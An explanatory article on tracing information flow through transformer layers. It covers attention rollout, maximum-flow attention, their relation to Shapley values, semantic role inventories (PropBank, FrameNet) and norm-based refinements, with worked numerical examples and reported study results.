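# Tracking attention flow and labelling it with semantic roles in transformers

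## Why does one layer's attention not show where information came from?

A transformer, the type of neural network used in almost all current language models, represents a text as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word. An operation called attention moves information between these vectors, and for each word it assigns weights to the words of the text. From the second layer on, each vector already combines information from several words, so a weight on a vector is a weight on the whole combination. Many people read the weights as a list of the words the model relied on, but this is accurate for the first layer at best.

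Research on this problem has two aims. The first, called flow tracking, is to follow information through all the layers, from the input words to a later position or to the model's output. The second is to identify the semantic roles of the linked words, which are the parts they play in the event a sentence describes. For example, one word may name the person who acted and another the thing acted on.

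### What happens inside a layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, so we can assume that "The courier delivered the package to the office with the truck" becomes eleven tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token (512 numbers long in the original design) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence.

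These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The original encoder had six, and GPT-3 had 96. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and the attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned weights. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key sets how much the first draws from the second, and the value is what the head copies across. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

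$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key (64 in the original model). Multiplying $Q$ by the transpose of $K$ gives a score for every pair of positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps long vectors from producing very large scores. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights belonging to one position are all positive and add up to 1.

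Suppose a head's scaled scores for "delivered" are 2 with "courier", 1 with "package" and 0 with "truck", leaving out the other words. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's result for "delivered" is 0.67 times the value vector of "courier", plus 0.24 times that of "package", plus 0.09 times that of "truck".

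This result does not replace the vector that was there before. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions:

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \text{Attn}^{l,h}(X^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Here $x_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l-1$, $X^{l-1}$ stands for the vectors at all the positions that the head can read, and the sum runs over the heads $h$ of layer $l$. Each head's output first passes through a further learned matrix, which brings it back to full length. FFN is the feed-forward block. It expands the vector at a single position, applies a non-linear function to it and shrinks it again, and it moves nothing from one position to another, so all traffic between words goes through the attention heads. (Real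 models also rescale the vectors in every layer, a step known as layer normalisation that the two equations leave out.)

The residual stream is the running vector at each position. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the heads and feed-forward blocks have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, prefer this name to the more common "embedding", partly because the stream at a position often holds information about other tokens, which that word tends to hide.

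Which other tokens can contribute depends on the type of transformer. In an encoder, every position can draw on the whole sentence. In a decoder, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the model sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. A decoder needs this restriction because it learns to predict each word from the ones before it. In the courier sentence, an encoder can bring "truck" into the vector at "delivered". In a decoder, that vector never contains anything about the package, the office or the truck, so the model can connect the verb to the truck only at the position of "truck" or after it. The original translation model had both an encoder and a decoder. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder, and the GPT models are decoders.

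### From words to mixtures

In layer 1, a head reads vectors that each represent one token and its position, so an attention weight of 0.6 on "office" is a weight on the word "office". In layer 5, the head reads whatever layers 1 to 4 have left at the "office" position. As a simplification, assume the vector there is 40% "office", 35% "package" and 25% "delivered". If "truck" attends to this position with a weight of 0.6, it receives 0.24 of "office", 0.21 of "package" and 0.15 of "delivered". The layer 5 attention map might show no weight between "truck" and "package", even though "package" supplied nearly as much as "office".

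The number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of layers. In an encoder with eleven tokens, 1,331 different sequences of positions lead from one input word to one vector in the output of layer 4 (eleven choices after each of layers 1, 2 and 3), ignoring the choice of head at each layer. Attention rollout, the simplest way to track flow, sums over all these routes by multiplying the layers' attention matrices.

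How strong is the mixing in a real model? Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, gave an early measurement. They ran the twelve-layer version of BERT on 408 examples from a corpus of paraphrases, 21,723 tokens in all. For the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, they computed how strongly it would respond to a tiny change in each input vector $x_i$, and turned the responses into shares that add up to 1:

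$$c_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The median share of a position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer, still well above the roughly 2% that an equal split would have given each token. Through the first three layers, the original word was always the largest contributor. By layer 6, another word contributed more at 18% of positions, and in the last two layers this rose to 30%.

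At every layer, most of the context that a word's vector took in came from nearby words, though distant words contributed more in the later layers. In individual cases, the pattern could appear to follow grammar. In an example about a pie business that "doesn't fit the company's long-term growth strategy", the vector at "fit" took its context from nearby words at first and, towards the last layers, from the verb's direct object, "strategy". Nouns, verbs and adjectives kept more of their own input than prepositions and determiners such as "the" did.

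In a second experiment, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input vectors, then picked the nearest input vector from the same sentence. This recovered the right word for 93% of tokens. The two experiments' results are compatible, since a vector can owe a tenth of its make-up to its own word and still lie closer to that word than to any of the fifty or so others. The 93% therefore doesn't justify treating the vector as if it were the word. The shares also measure sensitivity to very small changes, which only approximates how much of the word is in the vector.

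*Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) checked that approximation and then used it to test attention maps. Attention weights describe exactly how a single head mixes its incoming vectors, so a good measure of contribution should agree with them there. On 1,800 examples from a corpus of sentence pairs, the correlation between attention weights and contributions from the previous layer's vectors was indeed above 0.85 for 90% of BERT's heads. The correlation was much weaker when the paper traced contributions back to the input words instead. After four layers it was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25.

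The direction in which a layer attends can differ from the direction its information originally came from. In BERT, early heads attended mostly to earlier tokens and later heads mostly to later ones. Yet when measured against the input words, the deep layers drew about equally on both sides. By then, the later tokens had absorbed much of the text before them, so a head that attended to them also picked up earlier words.

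Brunner and colleagues also proved that when an input is long enough, different attention weights can produce the same output, whatever the layer's depth. A head in BERT copies value vectors of 64 numbers. If a text has 100 tokens, the 100 value vectors cannot all be independent of one another, and one can shift weight among the tokens in at least 35 independent ways (100 − 64 − 1) without changing the head's output. The weights that the model computed are one of infinitely many sets that would have had the same effect. This result fed a wider dispute over whether attention explains a model's decisions. Pascual and colleagues kept to texts of at most 64 tokens because of this result, and the courier sentence, with eleven tokens, is well inside that limit.

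The two studies disagree about the special marker that BERT places between sentences, which many heads weight heavily. When Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, the peak on this marker in the middle layers disappeared, which suggests that the attention there had no effect. Pascual and colleagues concluded that the model stores general context at the marker and that later heads retrieve it from there.

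All of this evidence is early and comes from overlapping teams studying one encoder that is small by present standards. The percentages may not carry over to today's large decoders, but the mixing will, because every transformer layer adds information from other positions to the residual stream. The only exception is the first token in a decoder, which has no earlier tokens to attend to.

### Who did what to whom

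Even if a method measured exactly how much "courier" and "truck" each contribute to the vector at "delivered", you couldn't work out from those two numbers which one made the delivery and which was the vehicle. That requires a description of the event, for which linguists have a standard vocabulary. A predicate is the word that names the event or state, most often a verb. Its arguments are the phrases that name the participants, and a semantic role is the part an argument plays. *Semantic Role Labeling* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the task of the same name as finding the arguments of a given predicate and assigning a role to each. The output is a set of triples such as (delivered, the courier, agent).

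Two inventories of roles dominate the field. In *The Proposition Bank*, Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury (2005) describe PropBank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text in which annotators labelled the arguments of every verb. Palmer and colleagues thought a universal list of roles was too hard to define, so they numbered the arguments separately for each verb. Arg0 is generally the argument most like a typical agent, and Arg1 the one most like a typical patient or theme, the thing the action affects or moves. General modifiers such as time, place and manner are labelled ArgM and can go with any verb.

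FrameNet is instead organised around frames, each of which describes a type of event and its participants. Many words can evoke the same frame. For example, "fry", "bake" and "boil" all evoke one about applying heat, whose participants include a Cook, some Food, a Container and a Heating_instrument. The project has defined more than 1,000 frames. The frame for the courier sentence is *Delivery*. In PreMOn's entry for it, a Deliverer passes a Theme to a Recipient or to a Goal, a place that the Recipient can reach.

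| Phrase | Part in the event | PropBank | FrameNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| the courier | agent | Arg0 (sender) | Deliverer |
| the package | theme | Arg1 (thing sent) | Theme |
| to the office | destination | Arg2 (sent-to) | Goal |
| with the truck | instrument | ArgM, manner | not in the frame's short definition |

The last row is awkward to label. PropBank has a numbered instrument role for "open" (Arg2) and "cut" (Arg3) but not for "deliver", so the truck has to be labelled as a modifier. Chen and colleagues list a close parallel, a plumber who unclogs a sink "with a drain snake", under manner. The phrase is also ambiguous, because "the office with the truck" could mean an office that owns a truck, in which case the truck plays no part in the delivery.

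The choice of inventory matters when searching a model for roles. PropBank's higher-numbered labels change meaning from verb to verb, so "Arg2" is not a single role that a model could represent. FrameNet's labels are more consistent across related verbs. In both "Chuck bought a car from Jerry" and "Jerry sold a car to Chuck", FrameNet labels Chuck the Buyer, while PropBank labels Chuck Arg0 in the first sentence and Jerry Arg0 in the second. However, PropBank's labels record that both subjects are agents, which FrameNet's do not.

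Semantic roles are easy to confuse with grammatical ones. In "The courier delivered the package", the courier is both the subject and the agent. In the passive version, "The package was delivered by the courier", the package is the subject, but the courier is still the agent. The subject of an active sentence may not be the agent either. In "The window broke", the subject is the thing that changes. Leaving out all passives, Palmer and colleagues found that Arg0, the agent label, was the subject 96.9% of the time, but only 79% of the 37,364 subjects were Arg0. Most of the rest were Arg1. An attention head that only linked verbs to their subjects would therefore match the agent label in about four out of five active clauses. Only passives, or verbs like "break", would show that it was tracking subjects rather than agents.

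## How do attention rollout and maximum flow trace attention back to the input?

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to turn a stack of attention patterns into one score for each input token. Attention rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices together. Maximum-flow attention, which they call "attention flow", treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow between a given position and each input token. Both methods are easy to apply because they use only the attention weights a model computes when it processes a text, so they require no training or second run of the model.

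### From weights to a graph

The weights of one attention head form a square matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight with which position $i$ draws information from position $j$, and each row adds up to 1. Both methods start by averaging the matrices of all the heads in a layer into a single matrix $W$.

The next step accounts for the residual stream. Abnar and Zuidema write the vectors after a layer as

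$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)V_l$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of $W + I$ add up to 2. Halving everything brings them back to 1:

$$A = 0.5W + 0.5I$$

The equation assumes that what a layer adds and what was already there each contribute half. In a real model, the layer's addition may be much larger or smaller than what was already there, and the proportion can differ from one position to the next. The equation also treats a head as if it copied whole vectors, when it really copies value vectors, and it leaves out the feed-forward blocks.

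The adjusted matrices define a flow graph with a node for every position at every layer. The entries of $A$ are the weights on the edges between consecutive layers.

### A worked example with two tokens

Take an encoder with two layers and a text of two tokens. Suppose that the averaged attention matrices are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

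Adding the residual connection gives

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first position after layer 2 has raw attention weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but this doesn't necessarily mean that both tokens contribute equally to it, because each of the two vectors being weighted is already a mixture. Four routes lead from the first position down to the tokens, two to each.

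| Position passed after layer 1 | Token reached | Weights on the route | Product | Smallest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 0.75, 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| second | 1 | 0.25, 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| first | 2 | 0.75, 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| second | 2 | 0.25, 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.25 |

In rollout, a weight is the proportion of information that an edge passes on, so rollout multiplies the weights along a route. Adding the products for each token gives 0.45 + 0.075 = 0.525 for token 1 and 0.30 + 0.175 = 0.475 for token 2. These numbers are the first row of the matrix product $A_2A_1$. With more layers, the rollout matrix is $A_L \cdots A_2A_1$, and each of its rows adds up to 1.

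Without the identity matrix, the first row of $W_2W_1$ would be 0.4 and 0.6, giving token 2 more weight than token 1.

In maximum-flow attention, a weight is the most that an edge can carry, so a route carries no more than its smallest weight. Token 1 gets 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 and token 2 gets 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. These scores add up to 1.5, even though only 1 unit can leave the first position in total (0.75 + 0.25), because the method computes each score separately and both calculations use the same edges. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) says that a maximum flow measures "how much could be routed rather than how much arrives".

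Adding up the smallest weights works in this example because the routes to any one token share no edges. In deeper networks, routes do share edges. Suppose that a third layer lets its second position draw 0.3 from the first position below and 0.7 from the second. Four routes now lead from that position to token 1, and their smallest weights are 0.3, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9. But the first two routes share an edge that can carry only 0.3, and two of the routes also share an edge of that size at the bottom. The most that can reach token 1 is therefore 0.65. Finding this maximum in a large network requires a maximum-flow algorithm, a standard tool from graph theory that keeps sending flow until no route has room left.

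This makes the second method much slower. For a model with $d$ layers and a text of $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the cost as $O(d\,n^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2n^4)$ for maximum flow. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the first figure by 4 and the second by 16. (The rollout figure fits the tracing of a single position. Multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes time that grows with $n^3$.)

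### Tests on verb number and sentiment

Abnar and Zuidema's main test was a task where it is fairly clear which word should matter. The model reads a sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. They trained a small encoder with 6 layers, 8 heads and 128-dimensional vectors, and it was right 96% of the time. It predicted the verb's number from the last layer's vector at a special classification token added to the input.

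They then replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. These blank-out scores served as the standard. For 2,000 test sentences, Abnar and Zuidema computed the rank correlation between the blank-out scores and the attention from the classification token, which is 1 if both put the tokens in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The averages by layer were:

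| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Maximum flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods score much higher than raw attention. Maximum flow also reaches 0.70 by layer 3, two layers before rollout does.

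However, raw attention in the first layer already has a correlation of 0.69, about as high as either method achieves. Adding the residual connection lowers this correlation to 0.32. In the classification token's row, the identity matrix raises only the token's weight on itself and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The whole drop should therefore come from the classification token moving up the ranking. This suggests that a single token can shift these correlations a lot.

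The results also varied widely between sentences, with a last-layer spread of ±0.39 for raw attention, ±0.24 for rollout and ±0.22 for maximum flow. These are probably standard deviations, in which case even the better methods ranked the words poorly in a fair number of sentences. Abnar and Zuidema also compared the methods against input gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each token's vector. Rollout and maximum flow had a smaller advantage over raw attention by this standard, with last-layer scores of 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for maximum flow.

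All three methods correlated only weakly with input gradients on a second model, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative in sentiment. On 100 sentences, the last layer's correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for maximum flow, with spreads of about 0.2. Abnar and Zuidema call all three very low and the two new methods slightly better, but a lead of at most 0.05 on so few sentences is weak evidence. They reported no blank-out scores for this model, so it's hard to tell whether the methods failed or the gradients were a poor standard.

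In one sentence that the model got right, with "article" as the subject and "systems" as the distracting noun, both methods gave both words high scores. In one that it got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. Replacing that noun with a singular one flipped the model's answer, so the noun did matter in this case. Rollout tended to concentrate its scores on a few tokens, while maximum flow spread them over more. Abnar and Zuidema call rollout stricter because it passes information on in fixed proportions, but they found that this did not make it more accurate, and judged maximum flow more reliable.

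A later benchmark supports that ranking, but not the claim that rollout improves on raw attention. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, compared attribution methods on five text-classification datasets. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recorded the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall means that the method had found tokens the prediction depended on. Compared with raw attention, rollout did worse on four of the five datasets, and a maximum-flow method did better on four of the five. On one sentiment dataset, the average fall was 0.322 for rollout, 0.348 for raw attention and 0.371 for maximum flow. The strongest variant in most comparisons multiplied each attention weight by its gradient before computing the flow, so it used information about the output that the original method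 lacks.

### Keeping heads apart, and adding decoders

Averaging the heads discards what each head does individually. Abnar and Zuidema describe a partial remedy, which is to multiply a single head's attention matrix by the rollout of the layers below. The heads in those lower layers have to stay combined because a head's input is the residual stream, which includes the output of every head below it.

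Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, kept the heads apart all the way down. Their method, layer-wise attention tracing, begins at the top of the model with a fixed amount of attention and hands it down. If $a_h^{l+1}(j)$ is the amount that has arrived at position $j$ in head $h$ from above, and $w_h^l(j,i)$ is the weight that position $j$ gives to position $i$ in layer $l$, then position $i$ receives

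$$a_h^{l}(i) = \sum_j w_h^{l}(j,i)\, a_h^{l+1}(j)$$

At the input, the method adds up each token's amounts over all the heads. It leaves out the residual connections and feed-forward blocks because Wu and colleagues wanted to study attention alone. With a single head, the calculation is rollout without the identity matrix, so in the two-token example it gives 0.4 and 0.6 and ranks the tokens in the opposite order from rollout. With several heads, it passes attention from each head to the head with the same number in the layer below. But head numbering is arbitrary, so two heads with the same number are no more closely connected than any other pair.

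Wu and colleagues tested the method on two models, one that rated film reviews and one that tracked how positive or negative people's spoken life stories were from moment to moment. They compared each word's average attention score with a lexicon in which volunteers had rated nearly 14,000 English words from unpleasant to pleasant. Because strongly positive and strongly negative words should both matter for these tasks, Wu and colleagues predicted a U-shaped relation, and they found one for both models. Scores based on gradients showed no clear U-shape. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that attention is useful to examine by itself. The attention scores may also match people's idea of an emotional word better than they match what moved the model's output, and a comparison with human ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

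Neither this method nor the original experiments covered decoders. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods would favour early tokens in a decoder, because all later positions can draw on them, and advised a correction. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) worked out flow graphs for encoders, decoders and models with both parts in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. For an encoder, they connect a source to the input tokens and a sink to the final-layer positions of interest, such as the classification token alone. For a decoder, they keep only the edges from each position to itself and to later ones, and they put the sink at the last position, since the model predicts the next token from that position's vector. For a model with both parts, they also add edges from the encoder's final layer to every layer of the decoder.

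Metzger and colleagues rescale the decoder results to try to keep a token's position in the text from affecting its score. If every weight in the network were the same, every token should get the same score. In GPT-2, the first token still received the most flow regardless of the input.

The flow looks sensible in some of their examples. When GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is", the flow shifted towards "profession" as the model produced "doctor". They also trained a small model to find values that make a logical formula true. In the formula "b or (a and not a)", the value of $a$ makes no difference, and the tokens for $a$ received much less flow than $b$, wherever they stood in the formula. Computing the flow for a very short text took between 1.4 and 2.1 seconds per token on a personal computer.

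Another example from Metzger and colleagues counts against the method. A sentiment classifier rated "John is a good killer." as negative with a probability of 89%. Adding a smiling emoji cut the negative probability to 10% and raised the positive one from under 1% to 59%. Yet the emoji got little flow, and "killer" still had the highest score of the ordinary words. When they computed the flow for single heads, the emoji got the full score of 1.0 in some of them, so averaging the heads had hidden the token that changed the classification.

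### Are maximum flows Shapley values?

One argument for maximum flow over rollout is theoretical. In game theory, a group of players earns a joint payoff, and the Shapley value is a way to divide it. A player's share is the amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the group could form:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_R \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right]$$

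Here $v$ gives the payoff of any set of players, $n$ is the number of players, and $P_i^R$ is the set of players before player $i$ in the order $R$. The Shapley value is the only division that meets certain fairness conditions. For example, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount get equal shares. Researchers widely use Shapley values to explain machine-learning models, with the input features as players, but calculating them exactly usually takes far too long.

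Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that maximum flow gives Shapley values with little computation. The result holds only if all the players come from one layer, such as the input tokens, and the payoff is the total flow through the network. The algorithm must also run only once, on the full network, so that leaving out a player removes the flow that went through it. Each player then adds its own flow regardless of the order in which players join, so its Shapley value, the average over all orders, equals that flow. The result fails for players from different layers because the same flow may pass through more than one of them and be counted twice. They also argued that raw attention weights and rollout scores cannot be Shapley values, except in degenerate cases.

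Metzger and colleagues objected that tokens in the same layer may compete for a pipe elsewhere in the network, even with no direct link between them. In the two-token network, for example, token 1 can receive 0.85 by itself, token 2 can receive 0.65 by itself, and together they can receive 1. Token 1 therefore adds 0.85 if it joins first but only 0.35 if it joins second, which averages to 0.6. The same calculation gives token 2 an average of 0.4. Both averages differ from the tokens' individual maximum flows.

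Running the algorithm only once avoids this problem, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht pointed out that a network can have many maximum flows. In the two-token network, token 1 can get anything from 0.35 to 0.85 of the total flow of 1, with token 2 getting the rest. The split depends on the algorithm. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built the same network in two equivalent ways, with the source and the sink swapped, and the two versions gave different token scores for every sentence they tried. The rollout scores, 0.525 and 0.475, also form one of the maximum flows of this network. By the 2021 argument they would then count as Shapley values, which seems to conflict with the claim that rollout can't provide them.

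Both groups proposed a repair. Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define the payoff of a set of tokens as the sum of its members' flows. This makes the scores Shapley values by construction, a result the group itself calls trivial. In the two-token example, the joint payoff would be 1.5, more than the network can carry at once. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a small penalty that keeps the flow in each pipe away from zero and away from its limit. This leaves a single best solution, so the scores are well defined, but their proof still fixes one flow for the whole network, as the 2021 argument did.

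Even without these problems, the fairness conditions would only apply to dividing up the attention flow. When the tracing starts from a single position, the total flow is always 1, regardless of whether the model's prediction is correct or how confident it is, so a fair division of that total doesn't measure how much each token contributed to the prediction.

### Where people use rollout in 2026

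Rollout is now used mostly on image models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, so the rollout scores of its classification token form a heat map over the image. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) applies rollout to photographs of birds. In *Artificial intelligence-integrated multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, two senior retinal specialists judged such maps clinically plausible for the cases the model had classified correctly. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) uses rollout to compare a vision transformer's attention with where people look in a picture.

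Engineers also use the scores to decide which data to send. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a device that sends only the most relevant patches of an image to a server. Rollout over all the layers usually chose worse patches than the last layer's attention alone, because it accumulated noise from the early layers. Restricting rollout to a selected range of layers worked better than either method.

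The maps depend only on attention weights, so a picture of a cat and a dog yields the same map whether it is meant to explain the "cat" score or the "dog" score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes this limitation but keeps rollout as the most direct readout of how the model routes information. The study of bird photographs also runs a class-specific version of rollout that weights attention by gradients.

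Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared the maps from 13 attribution methods on 1,000 images in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. On a standard vision transformer, rollout was the most stable method when they slightly disturbed the image, but its maps were nearly flat, which left little room for change. The highest point of the map fell inside the box around the object 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point. They could not apply rollout to six of the seven transformer-based designs in the benchmark because those designs lack the single classification-token attention matrix that it needs.

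Depth may partly explain flat or uninformative maps. Every matrix in the rollout product has rows that sum to 1, and multiplying such matrices tends to make the rows more alike. One measure of this is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two rows that differ most. In the two-token example, it is 0.3 after one layer and 0.21 after two. At 0, every position has the same scores, so rollout no longer distinguishes where each position's information came from.

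Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured this figure in transformers that estimate a person's age from 72 blood and other clinical measurements. With rollout averaged over the test data, it was 0.17 in a model with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. The models' accuracy hardly changed with depth. The shared row was not uniform, so some measurements still scored higher than others. When they compared rollout with a gradient-based method, the two methods shared at least half of their top six measurements on average, but their rankings of all 72 were almost uncorrelated. They recommend rollout only as a description of how attention spreads through a model, not as an explanation of the prediction.

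For models that generate text, rollout serves mainly as a baseline. *DEX-AR* (2026) uses it as a baseline for models that describe images, tracing each generated word back to the image patches and adding up the maps. *RIFT* (2026) reports that few researchers have checked rollout against causal effects in decoder language models, and that the existing checks found moderate to weak agreement.

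## What do attention weights leave out, and how do later methods put it back?

An attention weight scales the value vector that a head copies from a position, so the size of the contribution also depends on the vector's length. If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a vector of length 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 to a vector of length 2, the weighted vectors have lengths 0.09 and 0.2. The position with the smaller weight therefore contributes more than twice as much. Attention rollout and maximum flow use only the weights, so they would rank the two positions in the wrong order.

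Both methods also assume that attention and the residual stream count equally, leave out layer normalisation and the feed-forward blocks, and produce the same map for every possible prediction. Since 2020, researchers have addressed these limitations mostly one at a time. Many of the newer methods still multiply together one matrix per layer, as rollout does, but use better values in those matrices.

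### Measuring vectors as well as weights

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn an incoming vector into a value vector, and $W^O$ brings it back to full length. Their norm-based analysis replaces the weight with the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$. To cover a layer with several heads, they add up the heads' vectors for each position $j$ and measure the length of the sum, in which opposing vectors can cancel.

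On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the standard deviation of the lengths $\lVert f(x) \rVert$ within a BERT attention head averaged 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

Attention weight and the length of the copied vector were often negatively correlated. The rank correlation was −0.69 for the marker that separates BERT's sentences, so heads that attended strongly to the marker tended to copy a short vector from it. It was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. This fits an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the marker when they have nothing useful to collect. It also supports Brunner and colleagues over Pascual and colleagues, who disagreed about whether attention to the marker has any effect, although a short vector can still carry some information.

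BERT reduces the influence of common words in the same way. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the attention weights hardly varied with word frequency (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the lengths on word alignment, where the correct answers are known. In a German-to-English translation model, they matched each English word with the German word that had the highest attention weight, and then with the one whose weighted vector was longest. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths, averaged over five trained models. Two older programs built only for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The study compared lengths with raw attention in single layers, not with rollout.

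### How much does a layer really mix?

A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the other two parts of the attention block. The residual connection is easy to include, because it simply adds the position's own vector. Layer normalisation is harder. It subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each number by a learned factor. The standard deviation depends on the whole sum, so it seems impossible to normalise one piece of the sum by itself. But after the model has run, the standard deviation is a known number, and each piece $y_j$ of the sum $y$ can use it:

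$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_j g_y(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

Here $m$ is the mean, $s$ is the standard deviation, $\gamma$ contains the learned factors, $\beta$ is a learned constant, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The pieces add up exactly to the output.

The team then calculated a mixing ratio, which is the length of everything that came from other positions, divided by that length plus the length of what came from the position itself. The table gives the average percentage for BERT and for RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained differently.

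| What the calculation includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Vector lengths | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights and an equal residual share, as in rollout | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual vector | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Rollout therefore assumes more than twice as much mixing per layer as was measured from the vectors. The measured mixing is low mainly because the attention heads add vectors that are much shorter than the one already in the residual stream. The mixing ratio varied from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT, so no fixed proportion would be right. It was higher in early layers than in late ones, and higher in small models (37% in a tiny BERT, 15% in the large version). In the middle and late layers, it rose to between 19% and 30% at masked words, which BERT predicts from context.

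Small differences in this proportion compound over the layers. If each of BERT's twelve layers kept 51.4% of a position's vector, as rollout assumes on average, only 0.03% of the final vector would have stayed at that position through all the layers. With 81.2% per layer, the figure is about 8%. Brunner and colleagues used gradients and found that a word's own share after the last layer was 10.7%. Their measure also counts information that leaves a position and comes back, so the comparison is rough, but the 8% from the lower mixing ratio is much closer to their result.

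*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023) argues that the ratio understates the role of context. The residual connection carries a vector that the layers below have already mixed with context, so a low ratio in one layer doesn't mean the vector holds little context.

### Vector lengths in rollout

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) tested step by step what happens when these lengths replace attention weights in rollout. Their full method, GlobEnc, also includes the second layer normalisation, which comes after the feed-forward block in BERT. It leaves out what the feed-forward block adds, because the block's non-linear function prevents an exact split.

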